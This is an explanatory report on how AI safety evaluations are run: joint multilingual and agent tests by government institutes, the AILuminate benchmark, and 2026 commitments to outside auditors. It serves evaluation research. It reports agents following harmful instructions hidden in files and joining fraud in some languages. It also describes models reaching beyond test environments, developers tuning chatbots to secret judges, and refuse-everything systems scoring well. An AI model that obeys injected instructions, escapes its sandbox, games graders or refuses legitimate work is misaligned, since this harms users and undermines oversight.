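A third model judged the same answers. Its verdicts differed from the raters' on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, with rates from 6.7% in Korean to 18.9% in Japanese. These rates probably include differences over whether an answer was a refusal as well as whether it was safe. The French rate was 8.3%, but the verdicts differed on safety in only about 3% of cases.

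The judge's most common error was accepting answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help. It also made obvious mistakes. In one case, a model mentioned a password it had been told to keep secret, and the judge marked the attempt to extract the password as failed.

Japan's institute published full counts for 800 answers, 400 from each model:

| | Raters: acceptable | Raters: unacceptable |
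|---|---|---|
| Judge: acceptable | 689 | 59 |
| Judge: unacceptable | 0 | 52 |

The judge agreed with the raters on 93% of these answers but flagged only 52 of the 111 that they found unacceptable. The zero in the table shows that the raters never overruled the judge when it called an answer unacceptable. The judge may have been lenient, but the raters could see its verdict and written reasons beside each answer, so they may also have accepted its objections too readily.

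There is some direct evidence that the judge influenced people. Korea's four reviewers often disagreed, and sometimes one of them changed a label on a second look. They reported that the judge's output had at times helped them reconsider. Japan's institute recommended hiding the judge's verdicts in future tests.

### Agents in nine languages

The Network published the first results of its third test at a meeting in Vancouver in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account. This time the institutes tested agents and divided the work into two strands.

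Singapore led the first strand, which covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two models acted as agents on 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. The agents could use simulated tools, such as email or a bank account. Singapore ran the main tests and wrote the labelling guides. Institutes then labelled transcripts in the languages their staff knew, and two judge models assessed the same transcripts.

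| | Range across languages | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A (larger, closed): tasks passed | 33–57% | 46% |
| Agent B (smaller, open weights): tasks passed | 14–35% | 23% |
| Judge C: disagreement with raters | 15–36% | 23% |
| Judge D: disagreement with raters | 23–41% | 28% |

The averages for the judges come from UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, a summary of the test.

The pass rates look alarming, but they measure competence as well as safety. What counted as a pass depended on the kind of task:

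| Kind of task | Tasks per language | What the agent had to do to pass |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks for something harmful | 93 | Refuse outright |
| The user's request is harmless, but a file or web page contains a harmful instruction | 38 | Ignore or refuse the hidden instruction without refusing the user |
| The user's request is harmless but vague or easy to mishandle | 25 | Finish it safely or ask for clarification |

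An agent that refused every request would have passed all 93 harmful tasks and failed the rest, for a pass rate of 60%. Such an agent would be useless, but its pass rate would be higher than either agent's in any language in the main results. Technical breakdowns also lowered the pass rate, because the total still included transcripts that raters marked "not applicable".

Seah and colleagues note that these rates are lower than in the earlier test of conversations, and cautiously suggest that agents may be harder to make safe. They may be right, but the comparison is weak evidence because the models and tasks were different, and a model in the earlier test could give an acceptable answer without using any tools. Separate pass rates for the three kinds of task would be much more informative, as France's institute pointed out.

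### Why raters and judge models disagreed

Some disagreements were about whether the task itself was malicious. In one task, the user asked the agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal account. The raters called this malicious, but the judge models treated it as an ordinary request. Other tasks were harder to classify. For instance, people may disagree about whether an agent should send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name.

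The organizers could have prevented some of these errors. They prompted each judge to identify which of the three kinds of task it was assessing, even though they already knew. France's institute wrote an alternative prompt that skipped this step and tried it with a different agent as a proof of concept. Seah and colleagues do not report whether it reduced disagreement.

Human raters and AI judges also disagreed about unfinished actions. Some agents began a harmful task, then stopped to ask the user a question. Raters usually failed these agents for partial compliance, while some judges passed them because the harm was never completed. One judge identified that an agent had started the task but still classed the result as an outright refusal.

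Unlike the judges, the raters could also choose "not applicable", for example when a tool failed so early that nobody could tell what the agent would have done. Some raters used this label freely, while others tried to decide between pass and fail. The main analysis excluded transcripts with this label when calculating disagreement.

That rule may have affected the results considerably. In Australia's own analysis of the Mandarin transcripts, Judge D disagreed with the raters on 45% of fraud tasks and 65% of leakage tasks, or about 55% overall. The highest rate for any language in the main results was 41%. Australia attributed the high rate for leakage partly to "not applicable" labels, which suggests it counted them as disagreements. A consortium should let people and judge models choose from the same labels, and should publish the disagreement rate with and without the cases that either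 the people or the models could not assess.

Judges were more lenient than raters in most languages, but this general pattern hides differences between the kinds of task. Japan's institute published pass rates for one agent's English transcripts according to its raters and one of the judges. Converted into numbers of tasks, they are:

| Kind of task | Passed by raters | Passed by judge |
|---|---|---|
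| Harmful request | 46 of 93 | 61 of 93 |
| Hidden harmful instruction | 25 of 38 | 10 of 38 |
| Harmless but vague request | 17 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| All tasks | 88 of 156 | 88 of 156 |

The judge passed 15 more harmful requests than the raters and 15 fewer tasks with hidden instructions, so both had an overall pass rate of 56%. They must have disagreed on at least 30 of the 156 transcripts. A consortium that compared only the overall pass rates would have concluded that the judge was perfectly accurate.

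### How much human raters would have disagreed

Seah and colleagues conclude that judge models do not perform as well as people. The test couldn't have shown otherwise, because it treated the raters' labels as correct. Judge C disagreed with the raters on 23% of transcripts, which is almost as good as a second person if two careful raters would disagree on 20%, but far worse if they would disagree on only 5%.

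Australia, Japan and Korea checked Singapore's English labels, and a second rater reviewed the Telugu ones. The Telugu raters settled differences by discussion where they could. These checks probably improved the labels, but a reviewer who can see the first label is not judging independently. The institutes did not publish how many labels changed, nor did they publish a kappa or a simple percentage for agreement between raters.

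Japan's English figures allow a rough comparison with Australia's. The two sets are close for most kinds of task, which is reassuring. The largest gap is in how the weaker agent handled harmless but vague requests. It passed 28% of them (seven tasks) in Japan's figures and 12% (three tasks) in Australia's. Even close totals can hide disagreements about individual transcripts, as the comparison with the judge showed.

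It is also unclear how independent the raters were of the judges. Seah and colleagues write that the judges' verdicts were "available as a reference" to raters, but also that Singapore, after feedback on the second test, kept the verdicts out of the main labelling sheet to avoid influencing people. UK AISI's summary describes the raters as reviewing the judge models' responses. All three descriptions could be accurate if raters could open the verdicts in a separate sheet, but then some raters may have looked and others not.

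If raters did look at the judges' verdicts, the true disagreement is probably higher than the published figures. Suppose a rater working alone would disagree with a judge on 30% of transcripts, but switches to the judge's verdict in a third of those cases after seeing it. The measured rate would then be 20%. The safest arrangement is to lock each rater's labels before releasing the judges' verdicts.

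### Languages and raters changed together

Each language generally had its own raters, so a lower pass rate in one language could mean that the agent behaved worse or that the raters were stricter. Korea's institute compared labels for 239 pairs of English and Korean transcripts. The agent passed only in English in 50 pairs and only in Korean in nine. The institute concluded that models need more safety training in Korean. That may be right, but stricter Korean raters or faults in the translated tools would produce the same pattern.

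The second test had already shown that raters in different countries applied the rules differently. When one model gave similar answers in English and French about disabling copyright protection, the French rater thought the answer was detailed enough to be harmful, and the English rater did not. Local law can also affect ratings. Canada's institute judged Cantonese answers by Canadian law, under which T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* is out of copyright, so a prompt designed to test copyright violation became harmless.

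Vij and colleagues attributed more than 80% of the differences between English labels and those in other languages to real differences in the answers. This suggests that raters caused a minority of the differences. However, the institutes' own annotators decided whether two answers really differed, and they had an obvious reason to think their labels were sound.

A consortium can separate the two effects at modest cost by having every group of raters also label the same 100 English transcripts. If two groups disagreed on 15% of them, the consortium could estimate the difference in their pass rates to within about 8 percentage points. Agent A's pass rates differed by 24 points between languages, so this estimate would be precise enough to show whether strictness could explain most of the gap. All the raters would need to read English well, and they might still be stricter in their own language.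 Having bilingual raters label transcripts in both languages would help check for that.

### Small samples, single runs and faulty translations

Each of Agent A's pass rates has a standard error of about 4 points. If the agent were equally safe in all nine languages and each language had its own random set of tasks, its highest and lowest scores would typically differ by about 12 points. The actual difference was twice that, even though every language used the same tasks. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the whole range, but it could easily explain a gap of a few points between two languages.

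Each agent attempted each task only once per language. If an agent refused a request in English and complied in French, it might have done the reverse on another attempt. France's institute looked for patterns in such cases and found none. Inconsistency between attempts can be common. In the cybersecurity strand, which repeated every task ten times, one agent had mixed results on 45 of the 79 tasks in one benchmark, solving each on some attempts and failing it on others.

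Translation caused a less predictable error, because the institutes had to translate parts of the simulated tools as well as the requests. Sometimes a name was written in one script in the task and in another in the tool, so the tool could not find it. In Telugu, Agent A failed for technical reasons on about 14% of the leakage tasks, compared with 1.3% in English.

Such faults can make an agent look less safe, by stopping it from finishing a harmless task, or safer, by stopping it from carrying out a hidden harmful instruction. Canada's institute suspected that Agent B protected sensitive information better in Farsi than in English because it was less able to carry out harmful instructions in Farsi. It expected agents to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at using tools in it. There were also real differences in behaviour. Both agents refused in English to pose as a telephone company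 and send a customer a fraudulent link, but complied in Telugu.

### Cybersecurity: many settings, three institutes

In the second strand, institutes from the UK, the EU and Australia tested two other open models, which they called E and F, on hacking exercises. The agent had to find a hidden piece of text, called a flag, for example by breaking a code or exploiting a weakness in a program. The exercises came from Cybench, which has 40 professional-level tasks, and InterCode, which has 79 easier ones. Scoring was simpler than in the first strand because the agent either found the flag or did not.

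The institutes agreed on a standard setup, with ten attempts per task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Each institute then changed different settings, one at a time.

| Setting | Change | Effect on success |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature (randomness of the model's output) | From 0.7 to values between 0.55 and 1.15 | Higher values hurt Model E |
| Token limit | Raised to 5 million | Almost none |
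| Prompt | Two versions with extra reasoning instructions | No clear effect |
| Tools | Removed direct access to either Bash or Python | No clear effect |

The institutes analyzed the results with HiBayES, the UK institute's software for hierarchical models. The data are the number of successes out of the attempts made for each task and setup. The institutes tried several versions of the statistical model and chose the one that fitted best. It includes effects for the task, the benchmark, the AI model and the settings, and allows the effect of temperature to differ between the two AI models. They started from the assumption that each setting had no effect, then updated the estimates using the data.

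The choice of benchmark had by far the largest effect. With the standard prompt, Model E succeeded in 67.5% of attempts on InterCode and 10.5% on Cybench, while Model F succeeded in 56.5% and 8.2%. This mostly confirms that Cybench is harder, and is little help in deciding how institutes should run their tests.

The small effects of the other settings are more useful but less certain. Seah and colleagues acknowledge that the intervals around the estimates were wide, so the test may have been too small to detect some settings' effects. Removing a tool was also a mild change, because agents that lost the Python tool could still run Python through Bash. They used far more tokens when they did, so a setting that hardly affects success can still make a test much more expensive.

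All the institutes also used benchmarks with the same faults. One InterCode task referred to a file as "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", which caused four of one agent's ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of similar problems in many other failed attempts.

### Whether the design could detect differences between institutes

The statistical model had no term for the institute, so it could not estimate variation between institutes, which a joint test is unusually well placed to measure. Adding the term afterwards would not fully solve the problem. Each institute changed different settings, so a fault at one institute could look like the effect of a setting, as with the different prompts in the pilot's reading test.

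The results offer some indirect evidence that the institutes did not differ greatly, since a large difference would probably have shown up as an effect of whichever settings they changed, and most settings had little effect. But such a difference could also have hidden a setting's real effect by pushing the results in the opposite direction.

A direct check would compare the institutes' scores under the standard setup. Seah and colleagues say that the baseline runs were meant to ensure consistent setups, but they do not report each institute's baseline scores. Even with those scores, three institutes would give only a very rough estimate of between-site variation. An estimated standard deviation of 4 points, for example, would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about 2 to 25. The comparison could still reveal a serious fault at one institute.

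The report's list of key findings also swaps the results for two models, and UK AISI's summary repeats the mistake. In the detailed results, raising the temperature from 0.55 to 1.15 cut Model E's average score on InterCode by 39% and left Model F largely unaffected. The detailed version is more credible because the HiBayES analysis and the counts of the agents' actions both support it. A final check should have caught the mistake, but responsibility was spread across nine institutes, which may explain why nobody did.

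### Korea and Singapore run the same scenarios

The Network does not appear to have published a fourth joint test by December 2026. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) describes a smaller follow-up by two of its members, Singapore and Korea. Each ran the same 11 scenarios ten times with the same three agents. The tasks were routine office and customer service work, such as handling refunds or setting up accounts for new employees, and no one tried to trick the agents.

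This time both institutes ran every agent, so their results are directly comparable. A run counted as fully safe if the agent met every safety condition that applied.

| Agent | Fully safe, Singapore | Fully safe, Korea | Conditions not applicable, Singapore | Conditions not applicable, Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger, closed | 57% | 35% | 4.5% | 16.4% |
| Larger, open weights | 36% | 14% | 12.1% | 18.3% |
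| Smaller, open weights | 14% | 3% | 26.0% | 82.0% |

Both institutes ranked the agents in the same order, but their scores differed widely. If a government required an agent to be fully safe in at least half of its runs, the best agent would pass in Singapore and fail in Korea. The institutes attributed the gap to differences in their setups and in the software around the agents. They had chosen to accept some of these differences to learn how much design choices matter. They did not report how much each difference contributed, though they could have investigated this by running a few scenarios in each other's environment.

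The size of the gap also depends on the measure. The closed agent met 84% of the applicable safety conditions in Singapore and 79% in Korea, a much smaller gap than the 57% and 35% under the stricter measure. That measure fails a run for a single leak, which makes sense if one leak can do serious harm. The two measures could support different headlines, so the choice between them belongs in the registered plan.

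The institutes handled "not applicable" more carefully than in the third test. If an agent never sent an email, they did not credit it with keeping secrets out of the email, and they reported how often this happened. In Korea, the smallest agent met 60% of its applicable safety conditions, but that figure comes from only 47 checks. The other 82% of the conditions never applied because the agent had failed at an earlier step.

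They also replaced general pass/fail judgments with 5 to 15 specific conditions per task. For example, they asked whether an email disclosed any API keys (codes that give access to a service) instead of whether it contained sensitive information. People then checked a tenth of the runs and disagreed with the judge model on 6 to 7% of correctness scores and 18% of safety scores.

The rate for safety is somewhat lower than the averages of 23% and 28% in the third test, but the tasks, judge and scoring method were all different. The judges in the third test were mostly too lenient, whereas this judge's typical mistake was to be too strict. It sometimes failed an agent just for reading sensitive data, even if the agent disclosed nothing. A correction for leniency based on the earlier test would have made this judge's errors worse, so each new test needs its own sample of human labels.

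## AILuminate: a safety benchmark built with the companies it grades

In the government tests, the institutes assessed models made by other organizations. The AILuminate benchmark grades chatbots on how often they give harmful answers, and many of the companies it grades helped build it. Its contributors also divided the work instead of each running the whole test, which makes mistakes harder to find.

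### Who built it

AILuminate belongs to MLCommons, a nonprofit that began in 2020 and grew out of a group that measured the speed of AI systems. MLCommons has the US tax status of a trade association. Its AI Risk and Reliability working group developed the benchmark, as described in *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025). Anyone could join the group, though most participants were researchers and engineers. Volunteers led its eight teams, and the group made design decisions by consensus. The paper does not mention a voting rule or explain how the group handled objections.

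MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA and OpenAI among the organizations whose staff have taken part, alongside many universities. Some of these staff hold leadership roles. The paper lists Peter Mattson, MLCommons' founder and president according to AIwire (2024), under Google, and Ghosh under NVIDIA.

MLCommons released the first full version, in English, in December 2024. A French version followed in February 2025, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025). By mid-2026 there was also a Chinese version and a draft test of resistance to jailbreaking, and MLCommons had tested 109 models in all.

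For English, MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* rates Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's small open model Gemma 2 9b as Very Good, and GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro as Good. These models date from 2024, so their grades are weak evidence about current models. The jailbreaking test results are newer but anonymized. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that nearly every system did worse under attack, some by a full grade or more.

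### Twelve hazards and 24,000 prompts

The working group first wrote a standard that defines 12 hazards:

| Group | Hazards |
|---|---|
| Physical | Violent crimes; sex-related crimes; child sexual exploitation; suicide and self-harm; weapons of mass destruction and high-yield explosives |
| Nonphysical | Nonviolent crimes; hate; privacy; defamation; intellectual property |
| Contextual | Sexual content; specialized advice |

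Some of the rules are easy to apply but harder to defend. An answer that gives medical, legal, financial or voting advice passes if it includes a disclaimer and fails if it doesn't, whether or not the advice is correct. An answer that recommends a dangerously wrong dose would pass if it also told the user to consult a doctor.

MLCommons paid three supplier organizations to write the prompts. It had considered more than 25 organizations and invited six to submit full proposals, which six of its members scored. Each supplier wrote about a third of the prompts and spread them evenly over the hazards. Half the prompts imitate a naive user who asks outright for something harmful, and the rest imitate a user who knows a little about safeguards and might, for example, claim to be a safety researcher. None imitates an expert attacker. Fifteen volunteers then each checked 30 to 50 prompts for realism.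 Together they checked at most 750 prompts across four languages, while the English set alone has 24,000.

MLCommons divided the prompts at random into a practice set and an official set, each with 12,000 prompts, or 1,000 per hazard. It published a tenth of the practice set and provides the rest on request. It keeps the official set confidential so that developers cannot train their models on it, and holds further prompts in reserve to replace any that leak.

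### Judges without published error rates

A group of judge models decides whether each answer breaks the standard. Some are open safety filters that MLCommons trained further for this task, and others are general models given special instructions. Using several judges makes the benchmark less likely to favor the developer of any one judge.

MLCommons also adjusted how cautious each judge was, using a measure of uncertainty called entropy. If a judge gives probability p to "safe" and 1 − p to "unsafe", its entropy is −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). With logarithms to base 2, a judge that is 95% sure has an entropy of 0.29, and one that is 60% sure has an entropy of 0.97. For example, a threshold on entropy can make an uncertain "safe" verdict count as unsafe, which catches more harmful answers but raises more false alarms.

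The judges were trained on human labels. Two contractors had three raters label each answer in a training set, and the majority decided the label. People also check a small share of the judges' verdicts. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the raters needed clearer instructions and that each answer needed more ratings, but they do not report how often the raters agreed.

They also publish no figures for how often the judges miss harmful answers or raise false alarms. They write that the judges were designed to miss as few harmful answers as possible and therefore have a high rate of false alarms. But the appendix includes a checklist of safeguards, signed off by two of the organizers, that describes the judges' rate of false alarms as reliably low. Both descriptions can be true only if "high" and "low" refer to different standards. In the second government test, by contrast, Japan's institute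 published how many answers its judge model missed.

MLCommons has a good reason to keep the judges themselves secret, because a developer could otherwise use them to filter its chatbot's answers and get a perfect score. Publishing their error rates would not create this risk.

### From a violation rate to a grade

A system's score S is the percentage of its answers that the judges mark as violations. MLCommons divides S by the score of a reference system. For the reference, it takes the two safest open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and uses the worse of their scores.

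| Grade | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% violations, whatever the reference |
| Very Good | At most 0.5 times the reference rate |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times |
| Fair | From 1.5 to just under 3 times |
| Poor | 3 times or more |

Individual reports give the grade boundaries as percentages, so readers can work out the reference rate. In MLCommons' *General Purpose Ai Chat Benchmark 0.5 Zh Cn Practice Ensemble*, a report from a trial of the Chinese version, the boundary for Very Good on violent crimes is 22.8%. That is half the reference rate, which must therefore be 45.6%.

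Suppose a system gives violating answers to 200 of 1,000 prompts about violent crimes, or 20%. Its ratio is 20/45.6 = 0.44, which earns a Very Good. If better small models became the reference, the same answers would earn lower grades:

| Reference rate | Ratio for a system at 20% | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| 45.6% | 0.44 | Very Good |
| 30% | 0.67 | Good |
| 12% | 1.67 | Fair |
| 6% | 3.33 | Poor |

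The reverse can also happen. A system that becomes more dangerous will keep its grade if the reference gets worse at the same pace.

When the reference violates the standard in 45.6% of answers, no system can be rated Poor, because even one that violated it in every answer would have a ratio of only 2.2. For weapons, the trial's boundary between Good and Fair is a violation rate of 89.5%. MLCommons calls the trial unfinished, and false alarms may have inflated the figures, so they are not a guide to the English version. But a relative grade cannot guarantee a minimum level of safety, and the trial's figures are hard to reconcile with MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, which describes Good as the minimum acceptable level.

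The English grades are sensitive to the reference too. Gemma 2 9b is small enough to count as a reference candidate and was rated Very Good, so its violation rate was at most half the reference rate. If one more small open model did as well as Gemma, the reference rate would fall by at least half. A system that had exactly matched the old reference would then drop from Good to Fair or worse, even with the same answers.

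At least one published grade seems to have changed. MLCommons at first rated four systems Very Good in English, not including Mistral Large with its output filter. Stanford HAI later reported a Very Good for Mistral Large with external guardrails on the same version of the benchmark. The cause could be a new reference, an update to the judges or a change in the system.

Relative grades are still useful because buyers can see from them whether a product is safer than free alternatives, and the standard rises as those alternatives improve. A consortium could keep these benefits and avoid the confusion by fixing the reference for each version and printing the violation rate beside every grade.

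### How false alarms distort the grades

Ghosh and colleagues argue that false alarms do limited damage because the judges make the same errors on the reference system. This would be right if the errors multiplied every score by the same factor. But false alarms add a roughly equal amount to every score, which pulls the ratios towards 1. The table assumes that the judges miss 5% of harmful answers and wrongly flag 3% of acceptable ones:

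| System | True rate | Measured rate | Deserved grade | Grade received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer system | 0.8% | 3.7% | Very Good | Good |
| Reference | 2.0% | 4.8% | Good | Good |
| More dangerous system | 8.0% | 10.4% | Poor | Fair |

A perfectly safe system would score 3% with these judges and could not be rated Excellent. On average, no system can earn that rating if the judges wrongly flag more than 0.1% of its acceptable answers, so the top grade may be unattainable for reasons unrelated to safety.

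MLCommons says the benchmark has enough prompts to limit the effect of wrong judgments, but adding prompts, like adding sites, cannot remove a bias that affects every score.

The benchmark also doesn't measure whether answers are useful, so a chatbot that refused everything could get a high grade. MLCommons accepts this as a limitation but expects such systems to be rare.

### Safeguards against the companies being graded

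A developer that hosts its own model could record the hidden prompts, because official tests run online and MLCommons has to send all 12,000 to the developer's servers. MLCommons asks developers not to record them. It also adds new prompts from time to time, which should help because a system trained on the old ones would probably do worse on the new ones.

Developers can also learn about the secret judges. MLCommons' *Technical Users* offers them an online practice test that uses the same judges as the official one and shows how the judges label each answer. A developer could collect thousands of these labels and train its chatbot to avoid answers the judges would label unsafe. MLCommons' rules discourage changes that raise a score without a matching gain in safety, and it can permanently ban developers that break the rules. But it relies partly on developers' own declarations to detect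 violations.

*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) examines 26 benchmarks, including AILuminate, for ways they could mislead users, and concludes that all of them have significant weaknesses. It rates each risk by multiplying its severity by its likelihood, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The risk that developers run a test as often as they like has a severity of 0.8 and an initial likelihood of 1, so it starts at 0.8. Because AILuminate doesn't allow official tests on demand, the paper cuts the likelihood by 70%, which lowers the risk to 0.24.

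That credit may need revising because MLCommons (2026) has announced a program, backed by Google, Microsoft, KPMG and Qualcomm, that would build practice and official tests into developers' work before a release. The program could help developers fix real problems early, but it would also give them more chances to tune their systems to the judges. A limit on the number of runs, published with each grade, would reduce this risk.

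The ratings in McGregor and colleagues' study are based on expert judgment, and when five of the researchers separately rated a different benchmark, they agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.53). Six of the study's 11 authors also helped write the AILuminate paper. They knew the benchmark well and were still willing to criticize it, but their study can't replace an outside review.

MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* are meant to stop developers from advertising only their best results. Companies may publish only official grades, must name the version and language, and may not compare grades from different versions. No one may publish results of the practice tests. This ban prevents misleading advertisements, but it also stops independent researchers from publicly reporting that a practice run contradicts an official grade.

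Developers can also stay out of the results. The French results on MLCommons' website name three systems, from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA, that qualified for inclusion but were left out because their providers prohibited testing or asked for the results to be omitted. To its credit, MLCommons names the systems, but it does not specify which reason applies to which company. Refusing all testing reveals little about a model. But MLCommons gives developers notice and a practice test before it includes their systems, so a company that withdraws after the practice test may have done so because it expected a bad grade.

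### Who decides what to test

Even if no developer cheats, its staff can influence which hazards the benchmark covers. The first version left out social bias, long conversations and expert attackers. Each omission had practical reasons, and nothing suggests that a company blocked a test its model would have failed. But the group works by consensus, so any member can object to a proposal, and outsiders can't see which proposals it dropped. The group also held no public comment period, as Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge.

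MLCommons answers the charge of conflicting interests by pointing to its directors' legal duties to the organization, the open process and the outside suppliers who wrote the prompts. It also sees "little to no long-term incentive to 'cheat' the benchmark". The outside suppliers are a safeguard, because no graded company had to write the questions. The claim about incentives is much weaker, because developers gain more from a better grade as more buyers rely on it. MLCommons wants buyers to use its grades and plans to turn them into a risk label for purchasing decisions.

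Another objection concerns all general benchmarks. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a policy research center, compares them unfavorably with drug trials, which test a medicine for a particular illness, dose and type of patient. West was not discussing AILuminate, but her point applies to its overall grade. A bank and a children's charity could choose the same chatbot graded Very Good even though they worry about different hazards. The separate grades for each hazard help, but they describe the general chatbot, not the bank's own version of it.

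### Dividing the work without losing the check

In the 2024 pilot, three institutes ran the same mathematics test, and Singapore's low score exposed a fault in its setup. AILuminate has no such cross-check. The working group wrote the standard, three suppliers wrote the prompts, and two contractors supplied the human labels, but MLCommons runs the test with a single set of judges. If the judges misgrade a certain style of answer, they will do so for every system, and there will be no other organization's scores to compare against.

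This arrangement is cheaper than repeating everything, and it lets specialists work on the parts they know best. But a fault in any part can spoil the result. If each of the four parts had a 10% chance of a serious, unnoticed fault, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. If two organizations each did all the work separately, each would be just as likely to make a mistake, but their results would usually disagree when one did.

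MLCommons could publish a separate violation rate for each supplier's prompts without changing the benchmark, because each supplier wrote about 4,000 of the official prompts, spread evenly over the hazards. With rates around 2%, a gap of one percentage point between two suppliers would be too large to be chance and would show that the score depends on who wrote the prompts.

A consortium that divides its work should give one outside organization confidential access to the prompts, answers and labels. That organization should have no products in the test, and its raters should not see the judges' verdicts. If the judges flagged 240 of a system's 12,000 answers, the raters could check all 240 for false alarms. Missed violations are harder to find. If the raters checked 300 of the other 11,760 answers and found nothing harmful, up to about 1% of the 11,760 could still be harmful. That would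 be almost 120 missed violations, half the number the judges flagged. Checking 3,000 and finding nothing harmful would lower that limit to about 12.

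## Outside auditors for frontier AI companies in 2026

AILuminate's grades would be easier to trust if an organization with no product in the test checked them. On September 29, 2026, executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX) promised President Trump an outside check on their companies' safety controls. The companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). On December 3 they agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year. They did not agree on who may do the audits or what an auditor may see, so the six audits could be too different to compare.

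### What the companies agreed to

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and makes sure they don't break into other systems. An internal team checks that these controls work, and an independent external auditor or evaluator then assesses them too. An independent committee of the company's board receives all the reports and makes sure problems get fixed. The accord followed a run of incidents at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI in which models had reached beyond their test environments.

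The accord had no deadlines at first. The companies agreed on them with the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists five commitments:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
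| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

Auditors are due a month before the standards they will presumably audit against. An auditor who arrives in December may be tempted to help write those standards, and would then be judging its own work. The board committee may also meet before the standards are in place, so its first review may cover little more than whether the company has hired people. There is no deadline for finishing an audit.

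Much else is undecided. Accounts of the one-page text and the December statement mention no rules on access, fees or publication.

| Question | What is settled | What is open |
|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies? | The auditor must be external and independent | Required skills, accreditation and the meaning of "independent" |
| What can the auditor see? | Nothing specific | Access to models, logs, code and staff |
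| Who pays? | Each company hires its own auditor | The fee, and whether the auditor may sell the company other services |
| Who reads the findings? | The board committee | Whether the government or the public sees them |
| What if a company misses a deadline? | No penalty | Whether the government would respond at all |

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to disclose how far third-party evaluators took part in assessing a new model's catastrophic risks, but it doesn't require them to publish the evaluators' reports.

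Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it, according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, a report from a small news site, says that communication with the task force will now go through the Frontier Model Forum. If so, the officials who follow the developers' progress will communicate with them through the developers' own industry body.

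The task force has used stronger language about incidents, and in October its leaders warned companies against late notification and inadequate fixes. But Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting. That meeting, on October 15, began a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. The period ends on February 12, 2027, twelve days after the companies' last deadline, and there may be no finished audit to learn from by then.

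Supporters disagree about how much the accord achieves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. An audit can't replace any of these, but it could give a court or regulator better evidence if the auditor keeps its records and someone outside the company can obtain them.

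### Auditing controls and testing models

Under the September text, the outsider would assess whether a company's controls work. Under the December statement, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, it would "monitor model safety". Few organizations are good at both jobs.

Suppose a company uses software to detect when a model tries to access a computer it is not allowed to access. An auditor of controls would confirm that the software is running, that its alerts reach a person and that staff respond. An evaluator would stage forbidden attempts and count how many the software missed. Software that missed half of them could still pass the audit if staff responded properly to the alerts it did raise.

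The number of staged attempts also matters. If the software misses 10% of attempts, 40 trials will almost certainly expose the problem, because the chance of catching all 40 is 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%. If it misses 1%, that chance is 67%, and the evaluator would need about 300 trials for a 95% chance of seeing a miss. A rare failure could still be serious if the model makes thousands of attempts.

International guidance offers limited help here because the government network's July 2026 document covers automated tests of models, not audits of companies. A consortium could require both model tests and company audits and let different organizations do them. Its report should then identify who did each, because readers could easily mistake a favorable opinion on a company's procedures for a finding that its model is safe.

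### Audit firms ask for rules

Some of the clearest criticism of the accord has come from people who sell audits. Avani Desai runs Schellman, a cybersecurity assessment firm that offers AI assurance. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) points out that the accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality.

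One danger Desai describes is that a firm may review controls it helped design. Another is that a firm tests only a few safeguards, finds them sound and issues a report that customers read as a verdict on the whole system. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties, published methods and an independent review of each assessor's work. Reports would also have to list what the assessor left out.

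Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, another audit firm, also called for rules in *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026). According to the article's summary, a credible market would protect the public and also protect careful auditors from competitors who undercut them.

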